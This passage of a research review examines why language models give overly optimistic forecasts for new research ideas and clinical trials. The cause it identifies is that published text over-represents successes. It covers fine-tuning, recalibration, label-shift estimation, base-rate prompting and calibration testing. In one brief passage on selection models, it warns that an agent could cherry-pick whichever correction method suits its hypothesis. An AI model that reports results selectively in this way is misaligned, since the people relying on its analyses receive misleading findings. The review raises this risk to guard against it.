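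A better experiment would train a model on sources with different success rates, then test it on a source with a rate it had never seen. To do well, the model would have to infer the rate from the description of the field and the evidence. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning teaches models to do this.

### Which of two ideas did better?

Other researchers have fine-tuned models to compare ideas instead of estimating probabilities. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, extracted pairs of methods from AI conference papers, each pair tested in the same paper. The winner was the method that did better on most benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 later pairs, up from about 51% before fine-tuning.

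On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the experts scored 60%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On leaderboards outside language processing, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, scored 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues.

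Both studies tested each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, but one that chose at random once and gave the same answer in both orders would score 50%. The untuned GPT-4.1's score of 51%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing, may therefore reflect some skill.

Even a perfect score on these tests would say nothing about how often ideas work. A common way to model comparisons gives each idea a score s, so that

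chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Adding the same amount to every idea's score doesn't change the predicted chance that one idea beats another. Suppose three ideas raise accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and three others lower it by 3, 2 and 1. Comparisons within each group produce the same pattern of winners, although every idea in the first group worked and none in the second did. Pairwise training can teach a model to tell better ideas from worse ones, but the model needs another source for the overall success rate.

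The exception is when one side of every pair is the existing method. The model then predicts whether the new idea improves on that method, and the share of new ideas that do is a base rate. *DeepImagine* (2026) trains models to make a prediction of this kind, namely whether patients in one arm of a clinical trial will do significantly better than those in a comparison arm, which may receive a placebo or standard care. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs of this type, each matching an unpublished idea with its baseline. The system was right about 21 of them (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. With so few pairs, the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished work.

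Published comparisons with a baseline would give a biased rate, because papers seldom present a new method that lost. In the fluid-flow literature, 93% of the articles that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed reported that machine learning outperformed the baseline. A model trained on such comparisons could learn to recognise each paper's own method and predict that it won. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, which suggests that it didn't rely on this shortcut. Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model's justifications began to cite an idea as "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates.

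### Survey experiments and clinical trials

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million individual responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. The experiments all come from TESS, the programme whose null results Franco and colleagues traced. The dataset is a promising source for a base rate because it holds participants' answers rather than the results that researchers chose to report.

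Kolluri and colleagues instead compared the spread of predicted answers with the spread of real ones in each experimental condition. On experiments left out of training, fine-tuning brought a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions 26% closer to the real answers, making them 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Training on some of an experiment's conditions improved predictions for the others by 71%.

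A model can predict people's answers more closely and still estimate a treatment's effect less accurately. Suppose real answers average 4.0 without a treatment and 4.2 with it. A model that predicts 4.5 and 4.7 is off by 0.5 on each average but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 4.0 and 4.5 is closer on both averages, but its predicted effect is 2.5 times the real one. To test whether a model recovers the base rate, researchers could simulate every experiment left out of training and compare the share of simulated effects that are significant with the share found in people.

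OpenAI and the biotech start-up Babylon Biosciences fine-tuned o3-mini to predict whether drugs would succeed in trials. According to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, they used scientific literature, the findings of 430 trials, and a grading system that Babylon's drug developers designed. On a blinded set of studies, the area under the curve (AUROC) rose from 0.65 to 0.84.

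That is a large gain in discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the model's forecasts match the base rate. Babylon's chief executive, Sacha Schermerhorn, told Fierce Biotech that a model that starts from published results will be "overly sanguine", and that fine-tuning was a way to add scepticism. Comparing the average forecast with the share of trials that succeeded would show whether fine-tuning added the right amount.

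### When the outcomes come from papers

The biggest hazard is that a developer may collect the known outcomes from published papers. The fine-tuning set then has the same filter as the pretraining corpus, and a proper score teaches the filtered rate very effectively. This could even damage a model that had already learned to discount published success. Suppose a model divides the odds in the example by 3 and gives each idea a 45% chance. A developer then fine-tunes it on some of the published ideas and tests it on the others:

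| Stated chance of success | Brier score on published ideas | Brier score on all ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, before fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 71%, after fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The developer's test shows a clear improvement, but the model's error on all ideas has nearly doubled. Keeping the test papers separate from the training papers doesn't fix this, and neither does testing only on papers published after the model's training data ended, because the same filter applies to all of these papers.

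*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) compares its fine-tuned model with a constant forecast equal to the success rate in the training data. This standard check is a good test of whether a model has learned more than the average. But if the training and test outcomes both came from journals, the constant would also be 71%, and beating it would not show that 71% was wrong.

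Balancing the outcomes, as in EDB-Bio, replaces the journals' rate with one the developer chose, but it can't restore missing kinds of failure. The GWAS catalogue consists mainly of published associations that passed a strict significance threshold, so Igoe and colleagues had few negative results to choose from. About 85% of their unsupported GWAS hypotheses were catalogued associations that had missed the threshold. One had a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁸, just above the 5 × 10⁻⁸ cutoff. A model trained on near misses like that one may not learn to recognize ordinary failures.

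Live forecasting questions don't depend on what journals publish, because people write them before the outcome is known. But those people still choose what to ask, and may prefer projects that have already attracted attention. Outcomes used to estimate a base rate should come from a complete record of attempts. A random sample of a few hundred attempts from such a record would be more useful than 100,000 outcomes from journals.

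## Can a trained model's forecasts be corrected when it answers?

Anyone who can see a model's forecasts can adjust them, even without access to its training. The simplest adjustment runs the odds identity backwards and divides the odds of each forecast by the selection ratio. If a model gives an idea a 70% chance and the ratio is 10, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.233, which is a 19% chance. On the log-odds scale, this is a constant shift:

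ln(new odds) = ln(stated odds) − ln(selection ratio)

The shift gives the right answer provided the model has fully learned the corpus rate and the ratio is the same for every kind of idea.

### Correcting twice

The first condition is riskier because a model may already have corrected for the excess of successes in published text. Suppose it has removed half of the bias on the log-odds scale, by dividing the corpus odds by √10, or about 3.2. It then gives the idea a 42% chance of success.

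| What the model has already done | Its forecast | After dividing the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the corpus rate | 70% | 19% |
| Discounted half of the bias | 42% | 7% |
| Discounted all of it | 19% | 2% |

The right answer is 19% in every row. In the middle row, the correction takes the forecast's odds from 3.2 times too high to 3.2 times too low.

Some current models would need a shift in the other direction. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, four models underestimated how many late-stage cancer trials would be completed. A developer who assumed that they were optimistic, and divided their odds by the ratio of 2.5 from the antidepressant trials, would have lowered a 71% forecast to 50%, when 75% of the trials were completed. (Completing a trial is different from finding a benefit, so the same models could still be too optimistic about benefits.)

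The shift used to correct the model's forecasts should come from comparing those forecasts with actual outcomes. The shift has to match the model's own error, and the selection ratio describes the corpus instead.

### Estimating the shift from known outcomes

Intercept-only recalibration adds one number, b, to the log odds of every forecast, chosen so that the average corrected forecast equals the observed success rate. For the model that gives 42% to ideas of which 19% succeed, b is −1.15, which divides the odds by 3.2 instead of 10. The method doesn't require knowing the selection ratio or how much of it the model had already corrected for.

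A hundred outcomes are enough to estimate the correction usefully. If the model gave all 100 ideas a 42% chance and 19 succeeded, the 95% interval for the divisor would run from about 1.9 to 5.2, and the corrected forecast would be between 12% and 28%. As with fine-tuning, the outcomes have to come from a complete record.

The two-parameter version, Platt rescaling, also multiplies the log odds by a slope, a, which corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too close to 50%. The cancer trials show why both parameters matter. The correction for each half of the 675 trials was fitted to the other half.

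| Model | Average forecast (75.4% were completed) | Brier score | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 |

Rescaling brought all four averages to within 0.1 points of the true rate. DeepSeek gained most because it had answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, an error a shift alone could not fix. Before rescaling, it did worse than a constant forecast of 75.4%, which scores 0.185.

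These corrections may not work for new trials, because the models had memorised many of the old ones. Given only a trial's design, they gave its exact registration number in 43% to 69% of cases. The four models' AUROC was 0.72 to 0.90 on the main set when the prompts left out enrolment figures, but only 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials whose status became final after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. A slope fitted to memorised trials would probably leave forecasts for new ones too extreme.

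A correction that improves one system's forecasts can make another's worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that multiplying its system's log odds by √3, which turns a 70% forecast into 81%, improved accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the same multiplier made a different system's Brier score 1.7% worse. Multiplying the log odds without also adding a constant leaves every 50% forecast at 50%, so it cannot correct a wrong base rate.

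If the error varies between fields, each field needs its own shift, but few fields have enough outcomes to estimate one. As a compromise, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a shared slope and shift plus an extra shift for each source of questions. A penalty keeps the extra shifts near zero unless the data clearly support them. Preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5 showed small gains, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear overall gain. The test questions concerned markets, statistics and world events, where selective publication of successes may matter little.

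### Estimating the shift without outcomes

A developer can use methods for "label shift" to estimate the success rate of a list of new ideas before any results are known. These methods assume that successes and failures each look the same as they did in the training data and that only their proportions have changed. A filter that depends only on the outcome meets this assumption.

The best-known method is an expectation-maximization algorithm that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out its steps. For two outcomes, they are:

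1. Start with the training rate as the estimate of the new rate.
2. Multiply the odds of each forecast by the odds of the estimated rate, divided by the odds of the training rate.
3. Take the average of the adjusted forecasts as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose that 20% of ideas work, that the filter has raised this to 71% in the corpus, and that a promising pilot result appears in 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. A model that learned the corpus perfectly gives a 91% chance to ideas with a promising pilot and 38% to the rest. Only 32% of new ideas have a promising pilot, compared with 63% of published ones, so the average forecast for new ideas is 55%. Replacing the 71% with this average and recomputing the forecasts gives a new average of 43%, and further rounds give 35% and 30%. The estimates eventually settle at the true base rate of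 20%, without using the outcomes of any new ideas.

This works because the 32% must be a mixture of the two kinds of idea:

0.32 = 0.8 × base rate + 0.2 × (1 − base rate)

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that the algorithm finds the true rate when the label-shift assumption holds. But small departures from the assumptions can ruin the estimate:

| Situation | Estimated base rate (true rate 20%) |
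|---|---|
| The model copies the corpus, and only the outcome affects reporting | 20% |
| The model has already discounted half of the bias | 0% |
| 9% of failures with a promising pilot get published, and 5.25% of other failures | 4% |

The second row shows the double correction again, in a worse form. The algorithm assumes that the forecasts are calibrated to the training rate, a requirement that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also stresses. A developer could meet this requirement by first recalibrating the model on published outcomes. That would be a mistake as a final step, but here it returns the forecasts to the corpus rate, where the algorithm needs to start. The recalibration needs to include a shift as well as a slope, because *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found that adjusting the slope alone left a systematic bias in average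 forecasts.

Recalibration doesn't help with the third row, because it assumes that published failures are representative of all failures. Journals may well prefer surprising failures, and then published failures look more promising than failures in general. The overall selection ratio is unchanged, because 6% of all failures still get published in that row. Some kinds of failure, such as projects that ran out of money, never get published, which also breaks the assumption.

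An older method uses the mixture equation to estimate the base rate from the share of ideas that a model labels as successes. It requires knowing how often the model gives that label to actual successes and to actual failures. Here those rates are 80% and 20%. If they were 55% and 45%, an error of 2 points in the share of ideas labelled as successes would move the estimated base rate by 20 points. The weak AUROCs on new cancer trials suggest that this could be a serious problem in practice.

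Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes two that retrain the classifier with new weights, but reports that the Saerens algorithm did better in experiments when the classifier had first been calibrated. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the change in the success rate depend on chosen features, such as an idea's field. This would allow a different selection ratio in each field, but successes and failures within a field would still have to look the same in the corpus as among new ideas. These methods are all for ordinary classifiers, and using them to correct a language model's forecasts of new ideas is still a proposal.

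### Giving the model a base rate

Users who can't recalibrate a model can still change its prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions about future events. In one prompt, they asked for the historical frequency of similar events as a starting point, and in another they asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. These prompts improved the Brier score by 0.011 and 0.014, from an average of a little over 0.2. Neither gain was significant in the main analysis, though both were in a simpler one. Asking for several reference classes (groups of similar past cases) improved the score by only 0.004, and asking for Bayesian reasoning made it worse by 0.030.

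The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the prompts gave them no new information. If a model's estimate of the historical frequency comes from a filtered corpus, asking for that estimate first only makes the bias more explicit.

Supplying a number from outside should help more, and models in OptimismBench did repeat a stated rate exactly. The harder task is to combine the rate with other evidence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, compared two ways of doing this. In the first, a model read all the evidence and the base rate in one prompt and gave a forecast. In the second, the model judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured each answer, without seeing the rest, and a program combined these judgments with the base rate by Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no question, that is

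final odds = base-rate odds × strength of evidence 1 × strength of evidence 2 × …

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no base rate | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One prompt, with base rate | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Separate judgments, no base rate | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| Separate judgments, with base rate | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The base rate helped in both cases, but far more when the program did the arithmetic. Part of the gain came from repeating each judgment. Without the repeats, the second method used about as much text as a single prompt and still scored 0.222. But Chen and colleagues took base rates from historical data only when a reliable series existed, and otherwise usually asked the model for one. For new ideas, the model could again give the corpus rate.

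A smaller test in *AutoDiscovery* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis read new evidence and gave a probability of 0.51, as if it had no prior. An explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. This single example shows that the model neglected its prior, but it doesn't show that 0.74 was more accurate.

Showing a model an outside forecast can also reduce what the model adds. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined the forecasts of four models with outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts, but combining model and outside forecasts improved on the outside forecasts by 3.4%. When a model saw the outside forecast before answering, the maximum improvement in Brier score from adding its own forecast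 fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

This suggests asking for forecasts first and applying the base rate afterwards. A user could collect the model's forecasts for a sample of ideas from one class, then shift them all until their average matches the class's known success rate. This correction requires only the total number of successes and attempts, not the outcome of each idea in the sample.

Giving a model the base rate will matter less when the model can easily find better evidence. Murphy gave a search agent the historical frequency for each type of question and saw a negligible effect, which he or she attributes to the better data the agent found. An agent researching a new idea may find mostly published successes, so a supplied rate could be more valuable there.

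### Choosing the reference class

The right base rate depends on which past attempts count as similar and what counts as success. The cancer trials, all of which had posted results, give four different answers:

| Trials | What counts as failure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Started by 2015 | Stopping early for any reason | 84% |
| Started after 2015 | Stopping early for any reason | 75% |
| Started after 2015 | Stopping early, leaving out stops for recruitment, funding or business reasons | 88% |
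| Started after 2015 | Stopping early because the treatment seemed not to work | 94% |

A sponsor deciding whether to fund a trial needs a figure like the one in the second row, because money spent on a trial that can't recruit patients is also lost. None of the rows gives the chance that a treatment works, because a completed trial can still find no benefit.

Questions in the same broad class can have very different base rates. In Murphy's data, the answer to Wikipedia-based questions about whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1% was yes 1% of the time, while for one type of Wikipedia-based question about swimming world records it was yes 99% of the time. A single rate for all Wikipedia questions would have been useless for both types.

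Narrow classes are more relevant but contain fewer attempts. If 5 of 10 closely similar ideas worked, the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 19% to 81%. One solution is to average the narrow and broad rates, with more weight on the narrow one as its number of attempts, n, grows. Tiwari and colleagues used a weight of n/(n + 50) to combine corrections for single sources with a general one. The same formula applied to base rates would give the rate from the 10 similar ideas a weight of 17%. If the broad rate were 20%, the combined estimate would be 25%. The constant 50 is a choice, and a larger one would keep the estimate closer to the broad rate.

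The reference class should use only features known before the outcome. "Start-ups that journalists covered in their first year" is a poor class if the coverage came after a start-up took off. The model also shouldn't adjust for a feature that already defines the class. If the base rate is for well-funded teams, raising the forecast because the team is well funded counts that advantage twice.

### Retrieving failures

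A system could also search for records of similar attempts and put them in the prompt. There is some evidence that relevant records help, but none of it shows that retrieved failures correct a base rate. Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts consistently improved predictions of experimental results. Bansal and colleagues cite concurrent work in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions of how much code changes would help. In their own tests, a description of the data and some sample rows helped only Claude Opus 5.5.

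Lee proposes a more direct test, using 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Models would predict each outcome five times, given no extra records, related successes, related failures, both, or both plus an analysis of why each failure happened. Lee expects predictions to get worse when models see only the successes. Lee would score the predictions by AUROC, which wouldn't change if the failures lowered every forecast by the same amount in log odds, so the test should also compare the average forecast with the actual success rate.

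Retrieving papers from the ordinary literature can reintroduce the bias toward successes. Chauhan points out that a query about a hypothesis tends to resemble abstracts that support it, while reports of null results may use different language. In political science, abstracts seldom mention null results. If 71% of published ideas worked and a search is twice as likely to return any given success as any given failure, 83% of the retrieved ideas will have worked. A model that had correctly discounted the literature might treat these reports as new evidence and raise its forecast again.

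Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A search that returned only the early papers would find many supportive experiments and reviews but miss the large replication that found little support for the theory.

Repeated reports cause a similar error, as when ten news stories about one successful trial are counted as ten successes. LEAP groups evidence that comes from one source and keeps a single item from each group. Without this step, its calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158.

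A registry search can avoid these problems if it selects entries by field, date and design, and uses all the matches or a random sample. Entries without results should stay in the count. If 15 of 100 matching projects succeeded, 65 failed and 20 have no recorded result, the success rate is between 15% and 35%. Dropping the 20 would give a falsely precise 19%.

### Running a selection model on the retrieved studies

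Where no registry exists, an AI agent could collect the published studies on a question, extract their effect sizes and standard errors, and run a selection model on them. This is also still a proposal, but it would let the selection model calculate how much to discount the published results, so the agent wouldn't have to estimate it.

The choice of method would be a large source of error. On the published antidepressant trials, the external-anchor method of Dan and colleagues lowered the estimated effect from 0.31 SD to 0.22, but PET lowered it to 0.03 and p-curve raised it to 0.35. An agent free to try all three could report whichever result suited its hypothesis, so its developer should choose the method in advance or require the agent to report every result.

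The tool also needs to be able to withhold a correction. Dan and colleagues calculate how strongly their anchor variable is related to the treatment effect before correcting anything. For sleeping pills, the relationship was strong when trials measured minutes of sleep (an F statistic of 25.7) but weak when patients rated their sleep quality on 21 different scales (2.4), so they gave no corrected estimate for sleep quality. An agent with a similarly weak anchor variable should return the uncorrected result with a warning instead of a precise but meaningless correction.

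The agent would have to analyse every study that matches its criteria, because the top ten search results have been filtered by the search engine as well as by journals. Even then, many questions will have far fewer than the 100 estimates that van Aert and colleagues recommend for selection models. The output would usually be an average effect. Converting that into a chance of success also requires the spread of true effects and the size of the planned study. For example, if true effects average 0.2 SD and vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.2, a new trial with 100 people per group has about a 38% chance of finding a significant benefit, compared with 29% if every study had a true effect of exactly 0.2.

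## How can one test whether a correction worked?

A correction has worked if the new forecasts match the outcomes of attempts that were not used to make it. To test a base rate, those attempts must form a complete record, with successes and failures in their natural proportions, because a tester who chose the proportions would be setting the base rate. The model must also not have seen the outcomes.

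### Where to find complete records

No source meets all of these conditions, but several come close.

| Source | Why it is nearly complete | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports | Journals accept studies before there are results | Many replications; unfinished studies drop out |
| Trial registries | Sponsors register trials before the outcome | Some results never appear; some fields change after the outcome |
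| Funded survey programmes, such as TESS | The programme has a list of every study it ran | Only studies that won a competitive review; models may know the older results |
| Company experiment logs | The testing software records each experiment | Companies choose what to share; teams may delete abandoned tests |
| Execution studies | Organisers assign the ideas and collect every result | Few ideas; some participants drop out |

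Company logs look like the most promising test data, because their outcomes are mostly private and a model is unlikely to have read them. But a success rate from one company may be wrong for another. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from a company that uses AI to predict A/B tests, cites evidence that only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing improve their main metric. A rule of thumb at Microsoft is that a third of ideas help, a third do nothing and a third do harm.

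Where nobody keeps a log, researchers can create a complete record by carrying out ideas themselves. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language processing. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, whatever the results. Random assignment prevented the researchers from choosing the ideas that looked most likely to work.

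Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas. After the experiments, reviewers gave the AI's ideas 4.1 and the experts' ideas 4.8, though this difference was not significant. Reviewers' opinions of untested ideas are therefore a poor substitute for outcomes, since a model that agreed with the early ratings would have seemed accurate before the experiments.

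The study doesn't give a base rate, because effectiveness was a score rather than a success or failure. A future version could define success in advance, for example as beating a strong baseline by a set margin. It would also need more than 43 ideas, because if 13 of 43 had worked (30%), the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 44%.

Dropouts also make the success rate uncertain. Of the 66 people who joined, 13 succeeded and 23 did not finish, so the rate among all 66 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the dropouts would have succeeded, to 55%, if all of them would have. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, since Si and colleagues report that only one person left because the idea was too vague and the others left for personal reasons.

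### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average forecast with the overall success rate, which makes it the narrowest test of a base rate. With forecasts q₁ to qₙ, and outcomes y₁ to yₙ that equal 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

average error = (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n − (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n

Medical researchers often report the same comparison as a ratio of observed to expected events. If 19 successes follow 100 forecasts of 42%, the average error is 23 percentage points and the ratio is 19/42, or 0.45.

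A correct average can hide errors in both directions. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, which is almost perfect. But the model's forecasts were too high for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%.

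The calibration slope, b, reveals errors of this kind. It comes from fitting the equation used in Platt rescaling to the outcomes:

ln(odds of success) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. In the heart attack model, the slope was 0.72.

Researchers calculate the intercept, a, in two ways. *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* fixes the slope, b, at 1, so the intercept measures the overall shift that the forecasts need. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the intercept and slope together, so the intercept describes only forecasts of 50%. If this second method gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, ideas with a forecast of 10% would actually succeed 25% of the time, even though the intercept seems to show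 that the base rate is right.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, but it can be split into parts. Group the attempts by forecast, so that group k has n_k attempts, a forecast of q_k and a success rate of o_k. If ō is the overall success rate, then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the forecasts separate ideas with different success rates. The last term depends only on the outcomes.

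The earlier example of pilot results shows why testers need all of these measures. In that example, 20% of ideas work overall, but the rate is 50% for ideas with a promising pilot and 6% for the others.

| Forecaster | Forecast with promising pilot | Forecast without | Average forecast | Miscalibration | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus | 91% | 38% | 55% | 0.126 | 0.243 | 0.80 |
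| Corrected once (odds divided by 10) | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0 | 0.118 | 0.80 |
| Corrected twice (odds divided by 100) | 9% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.055 | 0.173 | 0.80 |
| Gives every idea the base rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |

Applying the correction twice improves the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.173, but the odds go from ten times too high to ten times too low. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would think this correction had worked.

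AUROC is the same in the first three rows because the corrections don't change the order of the ideas. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery. The paper recommends reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot, which shows the observed rate at each level of forecast.

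### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose a model's average forecast is 40% and the true success rate is 30%. The number of attempts needed to detect this error with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.4 − 0.3)² = 165

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting an error of 5 points instead of 10 takes four times as many attempts, about 660.

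Failing to detect an error is weak evidence that a correction worked. If the true success rate is 30% and a correction lowered the average forecast from 40% to 35%, a test with 165 attempts would miss the remaining 5-point error about 70% of the time. Testers should decide in advance how large an error they can accept, and collect enough attempts to rule out anything larger. Estimating a 30% success rate to within 3 points either way takes about 900 attempts.

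The other measures need larger samples than a simple average. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite rules of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events for the slope and AUROC, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. At a 30% success rate, that means about 330 attempts for the slope and AUROC and 670 for the curve. Riley and colleagues consider these rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the forecasts vary. In one simulation of a perfectly calibrated model, they drew 100 samples of 100 patients each. Among patients given a 90% risk, the observed risk on the fitted curves still ranged from about 60% to 100%.

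These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Ideas from one company or laboratory tend to succeed or fail together, so each attempt adds less information. If the 165 attempts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the test would need about 310 instead.

### How a filtered test set misleads

Dooskin tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could tell from screenshots which version of a web page had won an A/B test. The tests came from the catalogue of an agency that helps websites sell more. Of the 337 tests with a recorded winner, the changed page (the variant) had won 257, or 76%. Anyone who always picked the variant would be right 76% of the time without looking at the pages.

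Many of the labels were also unreliable. Dooskin recalculated the statistics and found that 44% of the winners came from tests with no significant difference. Removing those tests still leaves an excess of successes, because the variant won 80% of the significant tests.

The full catalogue has 546 tests. If success means a significant win for the variant, and none of the tests without a recorded winner had one, the success rate is between 22% and 28%, depending on how many of the 36 winners listed without statistics were significant. Most of the difference from 76% arises because that figure excludes undecided tests and counts insignificant leads as wins. Even 22% may be higher than the success rate across all the tests the agency's clients ran, since catalogues tend to showcase successes.

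On the tests with a recorded winner, a model that gave every variant a 76% chance would appear perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.18. If only 15% of variants win in practice, the same forecasts would be 61 percentage points too high and score 0.50. A model that correctly gave every variant a 15% chance would score 0.55 on the catalogue, so a developer relying on the catalogue would reject that model.

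Dooskin uses Cohen's κ to avoid giving credit for always picking the variant. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In one held-out evaluation, Gemini's votes were unanimous on 33 pairs of pages, and it was right about 25 (76%). But the variant had won in 31 of the 33 pairs, and κ was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Across all the tests with significant results, κ was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. κ is a useful check on discrimination, but it can't be used to tell whether the base rate is 76% or 15%.

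Agreement between models can't replace checking against outcomes either. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a κ of 0.74, but each agreed with the recorded winners at only about 0.2. On another set of tests, fifteen experienced practitioners had an average κ of 0.53 with one another and −0.03 with the real outcomes.

The practitioners' test contained 25 wins for each version of the page. Like the balanced hypotheses in EDB-Bio, this mix is suitable for measuring discrimination but doesn't show the base rate. Testers can undo the balancing by weighting the cases if they know the natural success rate, which has to come from a separate, complete record. For a natural rate of 15%, each success gets a weight of 0.3 and each failure a weight of 1.7. This works if the successes and failures are random samples of their kind.

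Published papers also cause problems when used as the human baseline. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Ziyu Chen, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan compared ideas from language models with ideas in published papers. The models were much more likely to propose connecting or combining existing lines of work. Dahl (2026) objects in a comment that the models' ideas were first proposals, while the human ideas had survived early failures, funding decisions and peer review.

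For example, suppose 60% of researchers' first ideas are of the connecting kind, and 5% of those reach publication, compared with 30% of other ideas. Connecting ideas would then make up only 20% of published ideas. A model that proposed them 60% of the time would match researchers' first ideas but appear to overuse connecting ideas when compared with published work. Dahl has no data on the actual publication rates, so the comment shows that the comparison is inconclusive but doesn't rule out a real difference.

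Dahl suggests giving researchers the same background material as the models and asking for their first ideas. Another suggestion is to sample rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals. A test of base rates could also use this sample to include failures missing from the filtered text, although people may not keep records of the ideas they abandoned earliest.

### Forecasting registered trials

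Lee proposes two experiments on completed clinical trials. In the first, models would see only the information available at the start of each trial and estimate its chance of success. Lee expects the models to give high probabilities to trials that failed. That result alone wouldn't show optimism, because a calibrated forecaster can do the same. If half of the trials succeed and nothing distinguishes them in advance, the right forecast for every failed trial is 50%. A better test would compare the average forecast for all the trials with their success rate.

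The second experiment, described earlier, would compare prompts with and without records of related trials, using between 10 and 200 failure records. Lee reports no results for either experiment. The records could themselves suggest a success rate. For example, a model shown ten successes and ten failures might move towards 50% whatever the true rate is. To check for this, testers could vary the proportion of successes while keeping the number of records constant. If the forecasts simply follow that proportion, the model is copying the success rate in the prompt instead of correcting its base rate.

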